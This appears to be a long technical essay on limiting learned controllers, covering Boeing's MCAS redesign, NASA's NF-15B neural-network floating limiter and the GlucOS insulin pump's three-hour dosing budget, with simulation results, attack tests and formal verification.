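The repair gives up little, because MCAS still applies its full 2.5 degrees in a real approach to a stall. The FAA also found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS. If a false alarm from the sensor comparison disables MCAS, pilots therefore lose some column feel in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stresses that Boeing had to change little to make a wrongly triggered activation harmless.

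### What carries over to learned controllers

MCAS's commands added up because its limit applied to each command separately, regardless of how MCAS calculated them. A learned controller with the same kind of limit could therefore fail in the same way. Its designers need to check what resets the limit. MCAS regained its full authority whenever a pilot corrected it, even though a correction is evidence that the last command was wrong. When a person overrides a learned model, the override should not reset the model's limit.

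Raising a limit requires a new hazard analysis, whether or not the component is learned. Developers have a reason to widen the limits of a model that performs well, as Boeing did to give MCAS more authority at low speed. The new analysis has to cover the larger single command, repeated commands, and the time a person has to respond. It also has to include a simulation of the underlying fault, with the alarms and false readings that the fault causes.

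Comparing sensors is less useful for a learned controller, because it can issue a bad command from accurate inputs. MCAS responded as designed to a false angle, which a second sensor could have exposed. The redesign also makes each flight control computer check the other's trim commands, using the same data, to catch faults such as a damaged chip. Two copies of the same learned model would usually make the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it. A useful check has to compare the model with something built differently, such as a trusted controller, or limit the effect on the plant whatever the cause, as the cap on total stabilizer movement does.

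The rule of one activation per event suits MCAS because MCAS acts only in unusual manoeuvres with a beginning and an end. A model that steers a car or doses insulin issues commands continuously, so a limit on their total has to apply over a period of time or to the actuator's position. MCAS is also easy to turn off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, whereas a driverless car would need a trusted controller to take over from the model.

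## A neural network in an F-15: limits that move with the signal

In the 2000s NASA let a neural network adjust the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter, with the aircraft's conventional control law ready to take over as the trusted controller. The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help pilots keep control after damage or the failure of a control surface. Because the network learned during the flight, engineers could not test every possible command in advance. A small fixed cap, like openpilot's cap on steering torque, would have blocked the large corrections that a damaged aircraft may need, so the engineers built a limit that follows the network's command. It lets small changes through at any speed but large ones only if they are gradual.

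### What the network added to the control law

The F-15 pitches and rolls mainly with its stabilators, two tail surfaces that move together to raise or lower the nose and in opposite directions to roll the aircraft. NASA's aircraft also had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings.

The research control law first converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make. A simplified model of the aircraft then gave the control-surface movements that should produce this rotation, and a feedback controller corrected any difference between the desired and actual rotation. This works while the aircraft behaves like the model. But Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that if one stabilator jams, a pitch command has only half its expected effect and also rolls the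 aircraft.

The network added a further correction in roll, pitch and yaw. It was tiny by today's standards. The pitch part had seven inputs, such as the angle of attack and the pitch error, and its output was their weighted sum. It updated its weights every 0.0125 seconds, changing each weight *w* at the rate

−*G*(*Zx* + *L*|*Z*|*w*)

Here *x* is the input that the weight multiplies, *Z* measures the error in following the desired rotation, *G* sets the speed of learning and *L* restrains the weight's growth. The rule keeps adjusting the weights while the error persists, without identifying what has failed.

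Inside the network, the engineers capped the weights and gave the learning rule a dead zone, a range of errors that it ignored. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors that a healthy aircraft produced in moderately aggressive manoeuvres, so that the network would not keep adapting to trivial errors.

### Why the limits ran on a different computer

The network ran on a single-channel research computer, so it had no duplicate to expose or outvote a faulty result. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk. Their main concern was a hardover, in which the research computer would suddenly command a large, sustained movement of a control surface.

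NASA put the limits in the flight control computers, which had four redundant channels. A fault in the research computer could therefore corrupt the network's command but not disable the check on it, and nothing the network learned could change the limits. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that Boeing programmed the flight control computers and a different organisation, the Institute for Scientific Research, implemented the network.

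Because of the separation, the network's commands reached the flight computer four or five cycles (about 50 to 60 milliseconds) late. Burken, Hanson and colleagues found in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that such delays especially harmed the first version of the network. A delay causes an error that learning cannot remove, so the weights kept growing, which made the controls more sensitive and led to oscillation.

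### Why watching the aircraft's motion was not enough

The first safety monitor switched control back to the conventional law when the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude, rotation or acceleration. In a simulated nose-up hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never disengaged the network because the sideways acceleration stayed below the threshold.

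The pilots had asked that no disengagement change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight. To meet this, the engineers had to restrict the command before the aircraft responded to it. With the new limit, the same nose-up hardover produced only about 2.3 g.

### How the floating limiter works

A team at West Virginia University helped develop this limit, called the floating limiter. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, first considered 36 signals, half describing errors in the aircraft's rotation and half describing the network. In their simulations, any of the 36 could be the first to reveal a fault, so none was redundant. NASA wanted a scheme that was easier to validate, so the team reduced the list to six: the rotation error and the network's output in each of roll,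 pitch and yaw. The limiter that Larson and colleagues describe works on the network's three outputs.

For each output *s*, the limiter keeps an upper and a lower bound. At every step it sets the upper bound to the smaller of two values:

upper bound = min(*s* + Δ, previous upper bound + *R* × time step)

The lower bound works the same way in the opposite direction. Δ is how far the command may jump at once, and the drift rate *R* is the fastest a bound may move away as the command approaches it. If the command changes more slowly than *R*, the bound stays Δ ahead of it and never limits it.

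If the command catches up with a bound, three things follow.

1. The limiter clamps the command to the bound, which continues to move at the drift rate.
2. It tells the network to stop learning, and a timer starts.
3. If the command stays at the bound until the timer runs out, control returns to the conventional law. If the command turns back first, the timer resets.

A fixed range limit also applies, because a command that changes slowly enough would otherwise never reach a limit and could grow indefinitely. A command that crosses the fixed limit disengages the network. This limit serves the same purpose as the one on total stabilizer movement that Boeing added to MCAS after the crashes.

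Larson and colleagues used one drift rate before the simulated failure, another for the first three seconds after it and a third from then on. A healthy aircraft needs almost no correction, so the bounds could stay nearly still before the failure, but a failure calls for rapid adjustment. The table gives their settings for a stabilator frozen at its trim position, where it was already balancing the aircraft. The network's commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared (°/s²).

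| Setting | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted jump, Δ | 200 °/s² | 52 °/s² |
| Drift rate before the failure | 1 °/s² per second | 1 °/s² per second |
| Drift rate for the next 3 seconds | 150 °/s² per second | 50 °/s² per second |
| Drift rate after that | 500 °/s² per second | 90 °/s² per second |
| Fixed range limit | 775 °/s² | 300 °/s² |
| Time at a bound before disengagement | 0.25 s | 0.10 s |

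### A slow change and a hardover

With the pitch settings from the last phase, the bounds are ±52 °/s² when the command is zero. If the aircraft needs a correction of 200 °/s² and the network builds it up over four seconds, the command rises by 50 °/s² each second. This is slower than the drift rate of 90 °/s² per second, so the upper bound stays 52 °/s² above the command throughout and the full correction passes.

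Suppose instead that the research computer fails and suddenly commands 250 °/s². The limiter initially passes only 52 °/s². The bound then rises at the drift rate and reaches 61 °/s² after 0.10 seconds, when control returns to the conventional law. If the aircraft followed the clamped command perfectly, its pitch rate would change by less than 6 °/s in that time.

The next table compares the floating limiter with two simpler limits, a fixed cap of 61 °/s² and a rate cap of 90 °/s² per second. It assumes the range limit of 300 applies in every case. In the last column, a faulty network raises its command by 80 °/s² each second.

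| Limit | Quick correction of 40 | Slow correction of 200 | Hardover, after 0.1 s | Gradual fault, largest command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | passes at once | cut to 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Cap on rate | takes 0.44 s | passes | 9 | 300 |
| Floating limiter | passes at once | passes | 61 | 300 |

The floating limiter is the only one of the three that passes both useful corrections without delay. But it also lets a gradual fault reach a command nearly five times as large as a hardover can (last column).

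The limiter can also intervene needlessly. With these settings, it holds a correct command that jumps by 70 °/s² at the bound for 0.2 seconds, twice the permitted time, so the network disengages. Any jump above about 61 °/s² also disengages the network, whether or not the command is correct.

### How engineers chose the settings

The main constraint was structural. When a stabilator jams, the other control surfaces move to unusual positions to keep the aircraft level, which can put high loads on parts of the airframe even in gentle flight. Engineers had a computer model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft.

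NASA first tried to run this model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough either, because engineers had to correct it repeatedly using flight measurements. The engineers instead used it on the ground to predict loads before each flight and to monitor them from the control room. For the 2006 flights, they allowed only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was at most 70% of the design limit, the highest load the structure was designed to carry.

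For the later network, Larson and colleagues set the threshold at 80% and tuned the limiter in a simulator to meet both that threshold and the pilots' limits on acceleration. They then simulated rolls, 4 g turns and rolling reversals, inserting a hardover in each run and spacing these half a second apart across the runs, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. This covers much more than a single test in level flight, because a hardover during a hard turn adds its load to one that is already high.

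The table shows the peaks in two of the engineers' simulated hardovers, both starting from level flight. In the first, they had made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards respond to the angle of attack. In the second, they had frozen the left stabilator.

| Simulated failure | Vertical acceleration without limiter | With limiter | Sideways acceleration without limiter | With limiter |
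|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered canard response | 11 g | 2.5 g | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g |
| Frozen stabilator | 8.5 g | 2.5 g | 1.75 g | under 0.25 g |

Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit in the first case and 150% in the second. With it, the loads stayed well below 80% in both.

In a few simulations, the limiter disengaged the network unnecessarily, either almost immediately or partway through a manoeuvre. This usually happened in pitch, with the largest simulated failures. When the engineers repeated those runs with stick movements recorded from a human pilot instead of programmed ones, the problem went away because the pilot compensated for the aircraft's altered behaviour. Pilots also had to pull the stick back no faster than the limiter's drift rate. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise, since normal manoeuvres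 such as steadily tightening turns were still possible.

The project also restricted where and how the aircraft flew. The network operated only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95. NASA had planned supersonic tests but dropped them because of design difficulties and a lack of resources. Engineers froze the stabilator no more than 4 degrees from trim, because beyond that a sudden return to the conventional control law would have jolted the aircraft too much. In formation tests, pilots flew farther than usual from the other aircraft in case the network disengaged unexpectedly. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and checked each one.

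### What happened in flight

Before the 2006 evaluations, pilots deliberately disengaged the system during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals. Bomben and colleagues describe all the resulting disturbances as benign. Loads were mostly below 70% of the design limit, with a few peaks of up to 84% on the ailerons.

The network helped most when the simulated failure made the aircraft less stable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how much weaker the stabilators' response could become before the aircraft went unstable. In the most severe case flown both with and without the network, the network raised this margin from about 18% to 44%.

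The results with a frozen stabilator were mixed. Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Burken and colleagues report that, for holding a precise position in formation with the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating worsened from 4 without the network to 5 with it. One pilot found that the aircraft responded better in pitch. The other encountered a rolling oscillation that his own corrections sustained, and he rated the sideways handling 7 in two of the three failure positions.

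Such small differences need caution, because ratings taken later in the tests may reflect practice as well as the network. One pilot rated the frozen stabilator 5 for precise flying on his first attempt without the network and 3 on a later flight, because he had learned to fly with the fault.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to the weights. One weight in the pitch network, which reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, had also distorted the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have offset this. In their model, changing it from −0.15 to −0.5, the most its cap allowed, restored a normal response. But the roll errors during the oscillation were inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent harmful learning, so the network did not learn from them.

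Burken and colleagues then tested a revised network with different inputs, smaller dead zones and weights that decay over time. In the formation task, its average rating was 3. In rolls from side to side, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without the network, and the first network did no better. The revised network reduced the error to 7 by issuing much larger roll commands, which a tight fixed cap might have blocked.

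### Faults that a moving bound misses

The floating limiter was a strong defence, at least in simulation, against a sudden hardover, the fault that worried NASA most. It was weaker against gradual faults because the bounds follow a slowly changing command. In the pitch example, a command that rises by 80 °/s² each second never touches a moving bound and reaches the range limit only after 3.75 seconds.

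The aircraft had other protection in that time. The feedback controller would resist a slow push, the monitor on the aircraft's motion would probably disengage the network before the command reached 300, and the pilot could also disengage it. A slow fault also gives these defences longer to work. But the range limit has to be wide enough for the largest correction that a damaged aircraft needs, so it can't tightly limit a faulty correction.

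Some faults don't show up as a large command. Bosworth found that the first network's weights did not always settle. When a pilot repeated a test of moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the weights kept changing and one reached its cap. The aircraft followed the stick more closely, but the safety margin against fast oscillations shrank, and Bosworth warned that further growth in the weights could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. A limiter that examines only the network's output cannot detect this loss of margin until the output starts to change. The fixed caps on the weights restricted the drift directly, although Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspected that one cap also limited the improvement in pitch.

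A hardover is the worst sudden fault, and inserting one at every half-second of a manoeuvre tests for it thoroughly. The equivalent test for a gradual fault is to increase a command at just below the drift rate until another monitor stops it. The loads at that point show whether the fixed range is narrow enough.

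## An insulin pump that gives a dosing model a running budget

The floating limiter in the F-15 mainly restricted how fast a command could change. With an insulin pump the total matters more, because nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. GlucOS, an insulin delivery system from the University of California, Davis, gives its dosing model a running budget. In any three hours, the model may deliver only a limited amount of insulin beyond what a trusted controller would. Venugopalan and colleagues first described the system in 2024, revised their paper in October 2025 and published it in ACM proceedings in June 2026. One person with diabetes began using GlucOS to control his insulin in November 2023.

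### Type 1 diabetes and the value of dosing early

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose, the sugar they use for energy. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops making it, so people inject synthetic insulin or wear a pump that delivers it. The body releases glucose all the time, and a slow flow of background insulin balances that release. Meals add more glucose and need extra insulin.

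Too little insulin can kill a person in days, and years of high glucose damage the kidneys and heart. An overdose can kill within hours, because glucose falls so low that the person loses consciousness or has a seizure. The American Diabetes Association recommends keeping glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) at least 70% of the time. A level under 70 counts as hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, and under 54 as a more dangerous form.

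In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and a program adjusts the pump. The simplest programs react only to measured glucose, which makes them easy to check but slow. Synthetic insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, so a dose that starts when glucose is already rising takes effect late. A program that predicts the rise can start the dose earlier.

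The group's 2024 slides show an example from a real user, who ate a snack at about 9 pm. He had begun to digest it, but his glucose was still in range. Venugopalan and colleagues point out that the reactive program calculated that he already had enough insulin in his body, while the learned model started to deliver more.

The learned model is a small neural network that predicts how much glucose will enter the blood over the next hour, from any source, so the user doesn't have to report meals (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King, *Adaptability, Extensibility and Simplicity of the MetabolicOS*). It is trained on data from the user's own sensor readings and insulin records, with the heaviest penalties for errors at the peaks. On 30 simulated patients, this kind of prediction did better than the reactive program for 24 and worse for the other six.

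The model's dangerous mistake is predicting a meal that never comes. The body then has insulin with no food to match it, and the only remedy is to eat sugar in time.

### Why correct programs should agree on the total

GlucOS bases its limit on an argument by Venugopalan and colleagues that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, such as a full cycle of digestion and absorption, and differ only in timing. Food accounts for most of the insulin a person needs, and a meal releases the same glucose whichever algorithm runs the pump. Delivering less insulin in total would leave glucose too high, and delivering more would push it too low.

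If this is right, a correct model needs to deliver more insulin than the trusted controller only temporarily, and it offsets the extra by delivering less later. The group also describes this as borrowing insulin from the future.

The premise is an approximation. Insulin sensitivity, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose, changes over the day, so a unit at noon isn't exactly equivalent to a unit at three. Two good programs may also aim for slightly different glucose levels. Neither difference matters much if the limit allows some margin.

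A larger gap is that the premise doesn't specify how large the advance can be. Equal totals don't make a dose safe either. If a model delivered breakfast's insulin at midnight, the total would be right by noon, but the dose could kill the user before morning. Protection depends on the size of the budget, which needs a separate justification.

The designers base the size of the budget on background insulin. If the model doses for a meal that doesn't come, the glucose that the body keeps releasing uses up the surplus insulin, as long as the pump withholds its normal background flow. The model may therefore deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin in advance, which the body should be able to use up in the next three hours.

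### The clamp, step by step

The trusted controller in GlucOS is a PID controller, a standard type that responds to the size of an error, its duration and its rate of change. It uses only the sensor readings and the pump's records to calculate how much insulin the current glucose level requires and subtract earlier insulin that has not yet acted, much as people do when they work out an injection by hand. Pairing this controller with the dosing model adapts the Simplex design, in which a simple controller backs up a complex one.

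Each new glucose reading starts the same sequence.

1. GlucOS sends the recent readings and insulin doses to both the trusted controller and the learned model.
2. Each of them independently returns a command, which is a pump rate for the next 30 minutes.
3. GlucOS adds up the differences in dosing between the two over the past three hours. The sum is the part of the budget that the model has used.
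4. It converts the two new commands from rates to units of insulin and subtracts one from the other.
5. If this difference fits within the remaining budget, it stands. If not, GlucOS clamps it to what remains.
6. GlucOS adds the permitted difference to the trusted controller's dose, converts the result back to a rate and programs the pump.

Suppose a user needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, so the budget is 3 units, and the model has already used 2.5 of them. For the next half hour, the trusted controller computes a dose of 0.5 units and the model computes a dose of 2.5, a difference of 2 units. Only 0.5 units of budget remain, so GlucOS cuts the difference to 0.5. The final command is 1 unit over the half hour.

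Each command is set to run for 30 minutes, but the next reading normally arrives after five and a new command then replaces the old one, so the pump delivers only about a sixth of each command. If the record counts only delivered insulin, a model that always commands the maximum uses a sixth of its remaining budget at each step, or about 2 of the 3 units in the first half hour and 2.7 by the end of the first hour. If the phone loses contact with the pump, the last command runs in full and still fits the budget.

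Two fixed limits apply after the clamp. The final rate may not exceed a maximum in the user's settings, and it must be zero if the current or predicted glucose level is at or below a shut-off threshold. All this checking takes 0.019 seconds on the user's phone, compared with 2.2 seconds for the learned model.

The budget is stricter than the premise suggests, because both programs take the delivered doses as input. Suppose the model gives 2 units early for a snack. The trusted controller detects 2 surplus units and no rise in glucose, so it commands a rate of zero. If the model keeps the background flow at 1 unit an hour, it uses another unit of budget over the next hour. The record then shows 3 units of budget used, although the user has received only 2 units more than the trusted controller would have delivered running alone.

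Large meals also need more insulin than the budget allows, although these are the meals where an early dose would help most. If a meal needs 6 units, the model can deliver at most 3 of them ahead of the trusted controller, and the rest has to wait until the sensor shows glucose rising.

Other dosing software limits the doses themselves. AndroidAPS, an open-source phone app, caps each small automatic dose at the lowest of three values, according to its documentation page *OpenAPS features*. These are a set number of minutes of background insulin (such as 30, which would be 0.5 units for this user), half the insulin the user currently requires, and the room remaining under a ceiling on active insulin. Like the limit on total stabilizer movement in the redesigned MCAS, the ceiling restricts the accumulated effect directly. GlucOS's budget instead moves with the trusted controller, so it still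 leaves room for early dosing when a person already has a lot of active insulin for good reason. But the budget is only as sound as the trusted controller's own dosing.

### Whether three hours of background insulin is a safe amount

If one unit lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dl, 3 surplus units can lower it by 150 mg/dl. A level of 180 mg/dl, the top of the recommended range, would fall to 30. For a starting level of 120, the calculated result is below zero, so the overdose could be fatal if the user gets no sugar.

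The pump should prevent a fall of this size by withholding background insulin. Without insulin, background glucose would raise the user's level by about 50 mg/dl an hour, so three hours without new background insulin eventually cancels the surplus. The cancellation lags because the surplus starts to act straight away, while earlier background doses are still acting when the pump stops delivering.

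To estimate roughly how much this matters, assume that the pump delivers 3 surplus units at once, then withholds all background insulin for three hours, and that every unit acts evenly over *D* hours. If *D* is at least 3, the largest temporary surplus effect is 4.5/*D* units. The table sets *D* to six hours, the time Venugopalan and colleagues give for full absorption, and to three hours, the duration of action in their 2024 version.

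| Background insulin afterwards | Time over which insulin acts | Largest fall in glucose | Lowest level, starting from 120 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 3 or 6 hours | 150 mg/dl | below zero |
| Withheld for three hours | 6 hours | 38 mg/dl | 82 mg/dl |
| Withheld for three hours | 3 hours | 75 mg/dl | 45 mg/dl |

A user who starts at 120 stays in range with slow insulin, but with fast insulin the same budget can take them below 54, the threshold for the more dangerous form of hypoglycaemia. These numbers are only a guide, because real insulin doesn't act evenly and GlucOS would deliver the 3 units over an hour or more rather than at once. Even so, the safe budget seems to depend on how quickly the insulin acts and how low the person's glucose already is, while the actual budget depends on neither.

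The shut-off threshold helps little once the surplus insulin is in the body, so safety then depends on the user. GlucOS fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and warns the user if glucose is likely to become too low within the next 15 minutes. If the user is asleep, the alert has to wake them to be of any help. Six students with type 1 diabetes used only this alert for two months, and their average share of time below 70 mg/dl fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no comparison group, but the time fell for all six.

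A model that overdoses repeatedly does less additional harm than one might expect. In any three hours, it can add at most 3 units to the trusted controller's commands, or an average of 1 unit an hour. Once the trusted controller cuts its own command to zero, the pump delivers on average no more than the 1 unit an hour the body uses. The surplus therefore doesn't build up from one three-hour window to the next, a condition that a refilling budget must meet.

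This holds only while the trusted controller has the right background rate. If the user's true need falls to 0.5 units an hour, the same attack adds half a unit of excess insulin every hour until the shut-off threshold stops the pump. GlucOS has a separate check for such changes in the user's physiology.

### Results on 21 virtual patients

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the clamp on 21 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for this kind of work. They trained a separate network and tuned the trusted controller for each patient. They then ran the trusted controller alone, the model without the clamp, and the model with the clamp, all in the same scenarios.

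The table gives the average share of time patients spent between 70 and 180 mg/dl. The last column is the clamped model's gain over the trusted controller divided by the free model's gain.

| Age group | Trusted controller | Free model | Clamped model | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88% |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 85.23% | 82.38% | 12% |
| Children | 77.31% | 86.6% | 85.42% | 87% |

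The clamp reduced time in range by about 9 minutes a day for adults and 17 for children. For adolescents it reduced it by 41 minutes a day, which removed nearly all the model's benefit and left a gain of about 6 minutes over the trusted controller. The paper describes the drop as slight in every age group, which is fair relative to the whole day but not to the time in range the model had added.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The simulated adolescents may have needed large meal doses relative to their background insulin, so that the model ran out of budget at most meals. If so, a budget based partly on meal size would suit them better. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 21 patients were split into three groups with only a few in each, and the paper doesn't report how much individual results varied.

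The group then made the model malicious. In one test it gave ten times the dose the learned model had calculated, and in another it gave a tenth of the calculated dose. Venugopalan and colleagues give the averages for underdosing in their 2024 version.

| Model's dose | Time in range without the clamp | Time in range with the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 88.44% | 86.84% |
| Ten times as much | 0% | 78.22% |
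| One-tenth as much | 23.32% | 73.89% |

Without the clamp, the tenfold overdose kept patients in hypoglycaemia for the entire run, which would have killed real people. With the clamp, which is only a few lines of arithmetic, average time in range stayed above the recommended 70%.

The trusted controller alone averaged 82.48% time in range. A good model running under the clamp raised this by 4.4 percentage points. A malicious one lowered it by 4.3 points (about one hour a day) if it overdosed and by 8.6 points (about two hours a day) if it underdosed. If time in range captured the harm, a designer who thinks the model is almost always good would accept this trade-off.

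But time in range counts an hour at 190 mg/dl the same as an hour at 40. Under the clamped overdose, patients spent on average almost 22% of their time out of range. The paper doesn't report how much of that was low glucose, though preventing low glucose is the system's main security goal. In the group's human trial, the safety protocol would have stopped the study if anyone spent 8% of a week below 70 mg/dl, or more than 1% below 54. A patient could exceed both thresholds and still be in range 78% of the time.

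Both attacks were also crude. The group chose extreme attacks because they do the most damage when nothing limits them, and acknowledged that subtler ones are possible. A constant tenfold overdose is probably not the worst case under a budget, because it uses up the budget early and the trusted controller then mostly compensates. An attacker who understood the clamp would save the budget and use all of it when the user was asleep with glucose near 80, or just before exercise.

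An attack might also exploit the record. If GlucOS offsets underdosing against overdosing, and lets the model fall 3 units behind as well as get 3 units ahead, a model could withhold 3 units and then give 6 more than the trusted controller would. Neither constant attack would reveal this. A test modelled on NASA's simulated hardovers would use the full budget at a different five-minute step in each run, covering all 288 steps in a simulated day, then repeat the runs with underdosing first.

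### One user and one week of data

The user, called Bob in the papers, ran GlucOS with only the trusted controller for 67 days. On 31 January 2024 he switched fully to the learned model, with the clamp in place. The comparison uses the model's first full week. The table follows the 2024 version of the paper, which also reports the trusted controller's last week separately.

| Glucose (mg/dl) | Trusted controller, 67 days | Trusted controller, last week | Learned model, one week |
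|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| 54–69 | 0.59% | 0.48% | 0% |
| 70–180 | 96.35% | 91.90% | 97.22% |
| 181–250 | 2.79% | 7.62% | 2.78% |
| Above 250 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |

The apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Compared with the full 67 days, time in range rose by 0.9 percentage points, or about 13 minutes a day. Compared with the last week, it rose by 5.3 points, or 77 minutes a day. A 2024 conference poster used the last week as the baseline, while the text of the October 2025 paper uses the full 67 days, which is fairer because it includes more data.

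Even the smaller gain may be chance. The trusted controller's last week was 4.5 points below its own average, so one week can differ from another by five times the improvement the group reports. The absence of hypoglycaemia is also weak evidence. At the trusted controller's long-run rate, the user would average a little over an hour of it a week, which could be just one or two episodes.

The study can't separate the model's effect from other changes. The user knew which program was running, and there was no control group or repeated switching between programs. Venugopalan and colleagues mention that he also injected a different insulin by syringe, so the pump didn't deliver all the insulin that affected his glucose. The 2024 version calls the work a correlation study. A blood test of his long-term glucose gave 5.8%, close to the 5.6% or below of people without diabetes. This is an excellent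 result, but it reflects his overall treatment and can't show the effect of any one week or program.

Researchers can run controlled trials of such systems. *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at several centres in people with type 1 diabetes. A cheaper design for a single user would switch between the trusted controller and the clamped model over several months, using one or the other each week in random order.

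By July 2025 the user had replaced the learned model with a rule-based one similar to that of OpenAPS, an open-source project. The paper gives no reason. OpenAPS relies on the dosing settings that patients already use, such as their background rates and insulin sensitivity, and avoids complicated machine learning. Its core dosing function is still hard to verify, with 1,192 lines of code and 63 inputs and settings. The change supports the group's claim that the clamp works with any dosing program, because the user could replace the model without changing the safety code. But the only person known to have used the learned model in GlucOS for his own insulin later stopped, so the deployment provides little evidence about whether such a model is worth the risk in the long run.

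### What the share of control can show

GlucOS measured how control was shared during the model's week by recording which command reached the pump. The trusted controller and the model issued the same command 33.0% of the time. GlucOS used the model's command another 39.9% of the time and the trusted controller's the remaining 27.1%, or about six and a half hours a day. It therefore used the model's command in 60% of the cases where the two disagreed.

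Venugopalan and colleagues call this a suitable balance between giving the model enough flexibility to help and keeping the bounds tight enough to limit damage. The percentages alone can't establish that. A model that copied the trusted controller would always agree with it and add nothing. The time a model spends in control also depends on the limit, so a poor model under a loose limit could control the pump for much more of the day than an excellent model under a tight one.

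The 27.1% is also not a count of bad predictions, because some of these interventions may have stopped a harmful dose while others may have needlessly blocked early insulin for a meal that did arrive. GlucOS also switches to the trusted controller when a sensor reading is missing, so some of the interventions may be unrelated to the budget. The three categories add up to 100%, so commands that the clamp only partly cut, as in the worked example, have no separate category.

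Judging the balance requires knowing what would have happened without each intervention. The group's software for replaying past runs of the dosing algorithm could estimate this from each blocked command and the glucose readings of the next few hours. An intervention was useful if it kept glucose above 70 mg/dl when the full dose would not have. It was needless, and made glucose control worse, if the full dose would have kept glucose in range but the clamped dose let it rise above 180.

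A second test would vary the budget. The papers report results only for three hours of background insulin, so the only support for that size is the argument about background glucose. The same simulations could run the good model and the attacks with budgets of one, two and five hours as well. The results would show how much benefit each additional hour brings and how much more time patients spend below 54 mg/dl. Three hours might be close to the best choice for adults and far from it for adolescents.

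The share of control is more useful for tracking changes. If the trusted controller's share rose from 27% to 50% over a month with the same budget, either the model or the user's body would have changed, and someone should find out which. GlucOS could provide this warning with almost no extra work because it already records both commands.

### What the proofs cover, and where the bugs were

A clamp with a programming error could be worse than none, because people would trust it. The GlucOS phone app contains about 5,100 lines of code, but only 25 of them moderate the insulin doses. The group wrote formal proofs for those 25 lines and for the other functions that deliver or count insulin. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, not just the inputs someone tested.

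The proofs cover 31 properties of eight functions. The proofs for the clamp show, among other things, that the record covers the right period and correctly totals the model's insulin, that the conversion between rates and units is right, and that the difference stays within the adjusted bounds. Other properties are simple limits on the pump. For example, a background rate can't be negative, and small automatic doses must be at least 4.2 minutes apart.

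The paper reports that the work uncovered nine bugs. Seven involved commands with invalid parameters, such as a negative dose, a duration of zero or an end time before the start time. The others included poor error handling. The group found none in the core algorithms, although it had expected most of them to be there rather than in peripheral code such as the user settings.

However, some of the peripheral code does affect the budget. The paper's list of bugs includes a function that calculated the total insulin dose and returned a wrong upper bound under certain conditions. The clamp depends on correct totals, so if the software counts 2 units when the pump has delivered 3, the model gets an extra unit of budget even though the clamp is working as designed. In a system with a running budget, the code that records doses needs to be checked as carefully as the code that enforces the limit.

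The proofs also apply to a translated copy of the program rather than to the app's own code. The app is written in Swift, and no tool translates Swift into Dafny, the language used for the proofs, so the researchers translated the functions by hand, line by line. They kept the same names and ran the same kinds of unit tests on both versions. When they found a bug, they corrected the Swift code to match the proven version. These steps make a mismatch unlikely but don't rule one out, and a later change to the Swift code would need a new translation.

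A correct command must then reach the pump unchanged. The driver, which translates commands into the pump's own messages, has about 14,500 lines of code. If it sent a 3-unit dose twice, the user would receive 6 units regardless of the clamp's limit. GlucOS therefore compares the driver's outgoing messages with the command it issued, and switches to manual dosing if they differ. To test this, the group attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands. The check caught every alteration, and it raised no false alarms in a week of normal use.

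The proof of the clamp assumes that the clamp's settings are appropriate for the user. If the translation is faithful, the proof guarantees that a model with a 3-unit budget cannot exceed 3 units. It does not establish whether 3 units is safe for a particular person, which is a medical question.

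## Insulin dosing when the trusted controller is wrong

GlucOS's running budget limits how far the dosing model may depart from the trusted controller, so it protects the user only while the trusted controller's doses are safe. That controller calculates each dose from a few settings, including the user's insulin sensitivity. If the user's sensitivity has risen above that setting, the model and the trusted controller can both calculate the same overdose, and the record will show that the model has used none of its budget.

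### How a normal dose becomes an overdose

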